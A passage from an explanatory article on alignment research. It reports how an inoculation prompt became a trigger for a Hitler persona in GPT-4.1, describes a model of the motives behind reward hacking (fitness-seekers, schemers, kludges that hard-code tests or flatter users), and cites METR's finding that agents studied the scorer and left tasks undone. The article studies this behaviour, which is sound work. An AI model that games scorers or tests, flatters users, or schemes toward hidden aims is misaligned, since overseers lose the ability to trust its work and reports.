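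The inoculation prompt can become such a cue. A few examples in one data set led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question used a particular format. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In most runs, this nearly eliminated the behaviour in tests without the instruction. When the tests included the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the Hitler persona back in a substantial share of answers.

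These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's report that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested its models without the training prompt, which is when they would expect the method to look best. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, including its reasoning. In their experiments, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's.

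Including reasoning in the training answers also seemed to help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% in the original set-up to 3.1% with reasoning. But training on the same answers with the reasoning removed already lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the fall. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, and it is unclear how much of the problem remains there.

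### What reward hacking reveals about motives

Identical behaviour in training can have several motives behind it. The *behavioural selection model*, from a post of December 2025, is an attempt to reason about them systematically. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that it starts from "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI system's thinking that drive its actions. A pattern is more likely to survive if its actions during training cause training to keep it. Three kinds do well by this standard:

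- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want to keep their influence after training, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want it as a means to some long-term goal, like the robot that hides its aim.
- *Kludges* are collections of proxies that worked in training, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering the user.

All three behave alike in training, hacking whenever that earns more reward, but their behavior differs later. A capable system that wanted reward would have a motive to look for ways of getting it that never appeared in training, while a kludge would probably keep to variations of what had worked before. The CoinRun agent's habit of moving right would be a very simple kludge.

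The three kinds tie in training, so the model can't determine which one a system will have. The head start in the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues is one way such a tie could break. The follow-up post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system might revise its motives by reflecting on them, and that this could be the dominant influence.

The same difficulty arises with recent AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

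Training could have produced that interest in several ways. If earlier scorers had gaps and the agents earned reward by exploiting them, the reward was faulty. If the scorers were sound, working out what they checked may have become a stand-in cue for good work because the two regularly occurred together. Reasoning about scorers could also have become more common just because it preceded correct answers, as in the experiment with honest programs. Deciding between these explanations would require records of the agents' training, especially of the reward they received when they studied the scorer and left the task undone.
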